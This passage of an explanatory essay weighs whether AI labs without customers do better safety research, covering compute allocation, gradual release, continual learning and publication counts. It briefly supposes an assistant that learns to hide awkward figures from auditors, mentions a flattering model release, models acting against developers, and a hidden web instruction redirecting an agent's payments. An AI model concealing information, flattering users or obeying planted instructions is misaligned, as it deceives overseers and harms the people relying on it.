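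share sold = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%, or 1 ÷ (5 + 1) ≈ 17%

A founder therefore gains by raising small sums early and large ones later, as long as the lab keeps giving investors reasons to value it more highly. This encourages labs to seek results that investors can appreciate within months, such as a published model with good test scores, rather than pursue slow investigations that might fail, even if the work is good science.

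Ineffable has been working for at most a year, and its investors appear content to wait. If it spent $500 million a year, its $1.1 billion would last a little over two years, so the harder test of their patience should come in 2027 or 2028. LawZero's grants and DeepSeek's five-year lock-up give those labs more time, although DeepSeek's plan to list its shares may leave it with less.

Computing suppliers have also become important investors. Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mirendil and given money to LawZero, and Google has invested in Mirendil. Nvidia mainly wants these labs to use large numbers of chips. Sutton and Javed hope to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses and far less than one Nvidia data-centre chip, a result that a chip maker might welcome less than customers would.

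## Whether freedom from customers brings safety-relevant skills earlier

The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as their speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for differential technological development, which means trying to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. An AI lab could contribute by working early on safety-relevant skills, which are abilities that make AI easier to understand, control or defend against.

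Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, compare the idea to promoting low-emission technologies to curb climate change. They would consider delaying technologies that raise a risk and giving priority to ones that lower it, whether by making a dangerous technology safer, defending people against it or replacing it. In AI, interpretability research, which studies how a model reaches its answers, could make models safer. Software that repairs security holes could defend people against AI hackers, and a system without goals, like the one LawZero is developing, might replace riskier AI agents.

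Bringing safety-relevant skills earlier works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Freedom from customers may help a lab with the timing, but it doesn't improve foresight. DeepMind and OpenAI developed training from human preferences as a safety project, and it later helped turn language models into popular products.

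### Computing that customers would have used

A lab without customers can give its safety researchers the chips that would otherwise answer users' questions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice. A lab divides its computing into shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

Capability advances at a pace proportional to (xK)^ε, where x is the share of computing used for capability research and K is the lab's total computing. Gan sets ε at one half, so halving x slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the chance of catastrophe in every later month, so knowledge gained early protects people for longer.

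Gan starts with 50% of computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing from customers to safety research, most heavily at the beginning, reduces it to 51%, while customers lose about 11.5% of the service they would have had. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan assumed the underlying risks, so these figures don't estimate the real danger, but they illustrate how a lab could reduce the risk while slowing only its sales.

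A lab that gave up its customers might not spend the computing that way. If it kept the ten-to-one ratio between capability and safety, the shares would become about 91% and 9%. Safety researchers would have 1.8 times as much computing, but capability would also advance faster:

change in pace = √(91 ÷ 50) ≈ 1.35

Safety and capability would both arrive sooner, but Bostrom wanted safety to arrive first. The lab could change the order only by directing the extra computing power to safety. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has promised to keep safety ahead of capability but has not published how it divides its chips between them.

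Customers may also use less computing than Gan assumes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and that at most 27% of it went on serving customers, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in those months, and Tom's Hardware estimates that 66% of it, about $10.8 billion, was left after the cost of serving them, partners' fees and marketing. That is probably more than SSI has raised since it was founded.

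Customers therefore add far more to Anthropic's research budget than they use up in computing. The figures don't show how much of the benefit reaches safety researchers, because they combine all research, the training of new models, and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

A lab could instead keep its customers and commit a fixed share of its computing to safety. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But a company can easily break such a commitment, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment promise. Inspectors could count chips, and cloud companies can tell training from answering users, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder because one project can serve both.

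### What customers do and don't ask for

Businesses pay for AI that writes code and works through long tasks without supervision. The same abilities could help an AI break into computer systems or act against its developers' wishes. A lab without customers has less reason to develop these abilities quickly.

However, customers also want AI to be reliable and secure, and to stay within set limits. A bank won't let an AI agent make payments if a hidden instruction on a web page can redirect the money. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams consider that a company might pay for safety research to improve its reputation, comply with regulation or make its models more useful. Training on human feedback fits these motives well, because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend.

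Delaney and colleagues identified three areas in which they did not expect the incentives to improve much: safety by design, which includes building systems whose behaviour developers can prove in advance; the study of models deliberately trained to deceive, which researchers use to test safety methods; and the safety of groups of interacting AI agents. These areas are the best opportunity for a lab without customers. LawZero's predictor, for example, is an attempt at safety by design.

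A lab without customers may still want models that can code and work autonomously, to speed up its own research. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company claimed that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. A lab that hopes to reach superintelligence before its rivals would face the same pressure even without customers.

### Waiting for safety results

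A lab with no launch dates can hold back a model until its safety researchers are satisfied. Companies with customers sometimes wait too. Anthropic kept its first chatbot private for about a year and disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic could probably afford the delay because its sales were already growing fast.

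The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if several well-funded companies, including ones in the United States and China, stop together on terms outsiders can verify.

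A lab without customers has less to lose from a pause, since it has no users who could switch to a competitor's product. But its founders may still want to hurry because they believe a less careful lab will otherwise build superintelligence first. Founders who started a company to make superintelligence safe probably believe this more strongly than most.

Gan distinguishes the risk from each gain in capability, which is the same at any speed, from the risk that builds up the longer people use a model of a given power. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time but increases the second risk. Keeping a powerful model private protects the public from many kinds of misuse, but someone could still steal the model, or the model could act against its developers while staff use it. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess these internal risks before, rather than after, its staff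 use a model widely.

### The case for gradual release

Patel raised the main objection to a closed lab when he interviewed Ilya Sutskever. He could think of no other engineering field where people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because engineers saw these systems fail in use and corrected them.

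A simple calculation shows why use matters. Suppose that a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, and that the lab tests it in 10,000 ordinary conversations. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the public had a million conversations a day with the model, the failure would happen about ten times on the first day. Testers who deliberately provoke failures would have a much better chance than 9.5% of finding it, but they must first imagine what might go wrong. Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company recognised how serious it was only after the release.

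The comparison with aircraft is weaker for the worst outcomes. Engineers could learn from a crash because it destroyed only one plane, whereas Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gradual release protects people from such a loss only if smaller failures come first and are similar enough to warn of it. Release also shows competitors what is possible, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding Claude in 2022.

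Sutskever, who had come to favour more gradual release, expected it to change how people behave. He told Patel that governments and the public would want to act once they saw powerful AI, and that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety when their own systems began to feel powerful. He also expected fierce competitors to cooperate on safety, and said OpenAI and Anthropic had taken a small first step. SSI can't prompt any of these reactions while it keeps its models private.

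Developers don't always learn as much from release as Patel's argument suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* noted in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, covered only users of the Claude app, not business customers who built Claude into their own software. Companies that can see what goes wrong may also prefer not to publish it, because the findings could lead to lawsuits or discourage buyers. Only 4% of the corporate papers in the study dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the academic ones. No paper in either group studied addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

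### Secrecy and outside checks

Outsiders can test a released model even if its developer publishes little, but they can judge SSI's safety work only by its statements. Governments may also find it easier to act on a public product. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute.

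Labs without customers don't have to be secretive. DeepMind published a great deal while Google protected it from commercial demand, and LawZero has published the theory behind its predictor. A donor or government could make publication a condition of a grant, but investors in a company like SSI are unlikely to require it.

### Models that keep learning after release

Continual learning makes private testing and gradual release less reliable. Tests of an ordinary model remain informative after release because every customer uses the same fixed weights. If a model updates its weights as it works, customers soon have a model that nobody has tested.

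Suppose a developer checks before release that an AI assistant refuses to hide information from auditors. A customer then rewards it for finishing reports quickly, and it gradually learns that leaving out awkward figures saves time. Each change may be too small to notice, but the test result, though correct at the time, no longer describes the assistant the customer is using.

The developer could test the model again after every update, but there may be too many versions. If 10,000 companies each had their own copy and every copy changed once a week, there would be 520,000 new versions a year:

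10,000 × 52 = 520,000

A lab could check a random sample of its model's copies, limit how far each copy may drift from the tested version, or regularly reset copies to that version. A sample would miss rare problems, and the other two methods would sacrifice some of the learning that customers had paid for.

Patel described a more extreme possibility, in which copies of one model learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they have learned, something people can't do with their minds. He thought such a model could effectively become superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. A developer that tested each copy separately would still not know what the combined model could do.

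Several labs with few or no products are working on continual learning, including Ineffable Intelligence, Core Automation and, reportedly, SSI. If their methods worked before anyone had solved the testing problem, freedom from customers would have brought a riskier capability forward, the opposite of what Bostrom recommended. Customers might have slowed this work, because many businesses want software that behaves consistently, and a model that changes unpredictably would be hard to sell to a hospital or a bank. But businesses would also pay for an assistant that remembers its work, so the large companies have reasons to pursue continual learning too.

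The testing problem might be less serious if Sutskever is right that better generalisation would also make AI easier to trust, but he has published no evidence for this.

### Influence at the frontier

Anthropic argues that commercial success serves its safety mission. Sales pay for the expensive models its safety researchers need to study, and the company expects a successful business to have more influence over governments and other labs.

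There is some evidence that a lab with important models can influence other labs. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. A small lab without such models might not have persuaded them. Reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, although it was only a C+.

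Critics reply that Anthropic's commercial needs also change what it is willing to do. In thezvi's view, the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute asked it to reverse that decision. Competitors that copy a leader's safety policy can also weaken theirs when the leader does.

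A small lab without customers may keep its principles but have no effect on other labs. If SSI delayed a model for two years to make it safe, OpenAI and Google would keep developing theirs. Such a lab can have more influence by inventing a method that others adopt. DeepMind and OpenAI did this with learning from human preferences, which spread because they had published it and because it made products better. A safety method that made models less useful would probably spread much more slowly unless governments required it.

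### Who publishes safety research

Counting publications is the easiest way to compare labs' safety work, but it misses work they keep private. Delaney and colleagues found their 80 papers on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind and in a large collection of preprints, which they searched for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They sorted the papers by hand and used a language model to check their choices.

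A newer automated count covers all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and summaries. The share of accepted papers classified this way rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, while the largest labs became much more commercial. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Together, the three labs account for at most about a tenth of the safety papers, although the count probably missed some affiliations.

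The table compares the subjects in the two sets. The categories don't match exactly, and the conference papers include some by company researchers.

| Subject | Papers from the three companies, 2022–2024 | Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and similar training | 39% | 20% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Groups of interacting agents | 0% | 2% |
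| Models trained to misbehave for study | 1% | 0.2% |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0% | 0.4% |

The companies did relatively more work on human feedback, which improves their products, and on tests for dangerous capabilities. Their work on these tests gives some support to Anthropic's argument about access, since the tests are most informative on the strongest models, which companies own. But academics have no customers and still published little on the subjects that the companies neglected. Researchers also choose subjects because they interest colleagues or are easy to publish on, and they would still have those motives in a lab with no products.

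Totals for single companies are even less reliable. In one count of titles on company research pages, safety appeared to be a shrinking share of Anthropic's output, but the count left out a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. Google DeepMind publishes papers on biology and weather that the other two companies don't produce, which lowers safety's share of its output but doesn't show that it does less safety research. All three keep most research on their strongest models private.

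Comparing institutions by citations gives a different result from counting their papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of six leading American universities. Many of the companies' citations were for work on training methods and testing. Famous products may draw attention to a company's papers, so citations probably exaggerate the difference in quality.

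None of these counts compares product-light labs with labs that sell products. The Future of Life Institute also graded only companies whose models people can already use. Seven experts scored nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. DeepSeek, the closest of the nine to a lab insulated from commercial demand, received a failing grade of 0.47 out of 4.3. Its founder had funded it for three years by 3 June 2026, the cutoff date for evidence.

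DeepSeek's grade shows that a patron's money doesn't guarantee careful safety work. But the index gives credit for published policies, and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so the experts may have missed some of what it does privately. A fairer comparison would adjust for staff and computing power and include unpublished work. SSI would have to let outsiders examine its research before anyone could make that comparison.
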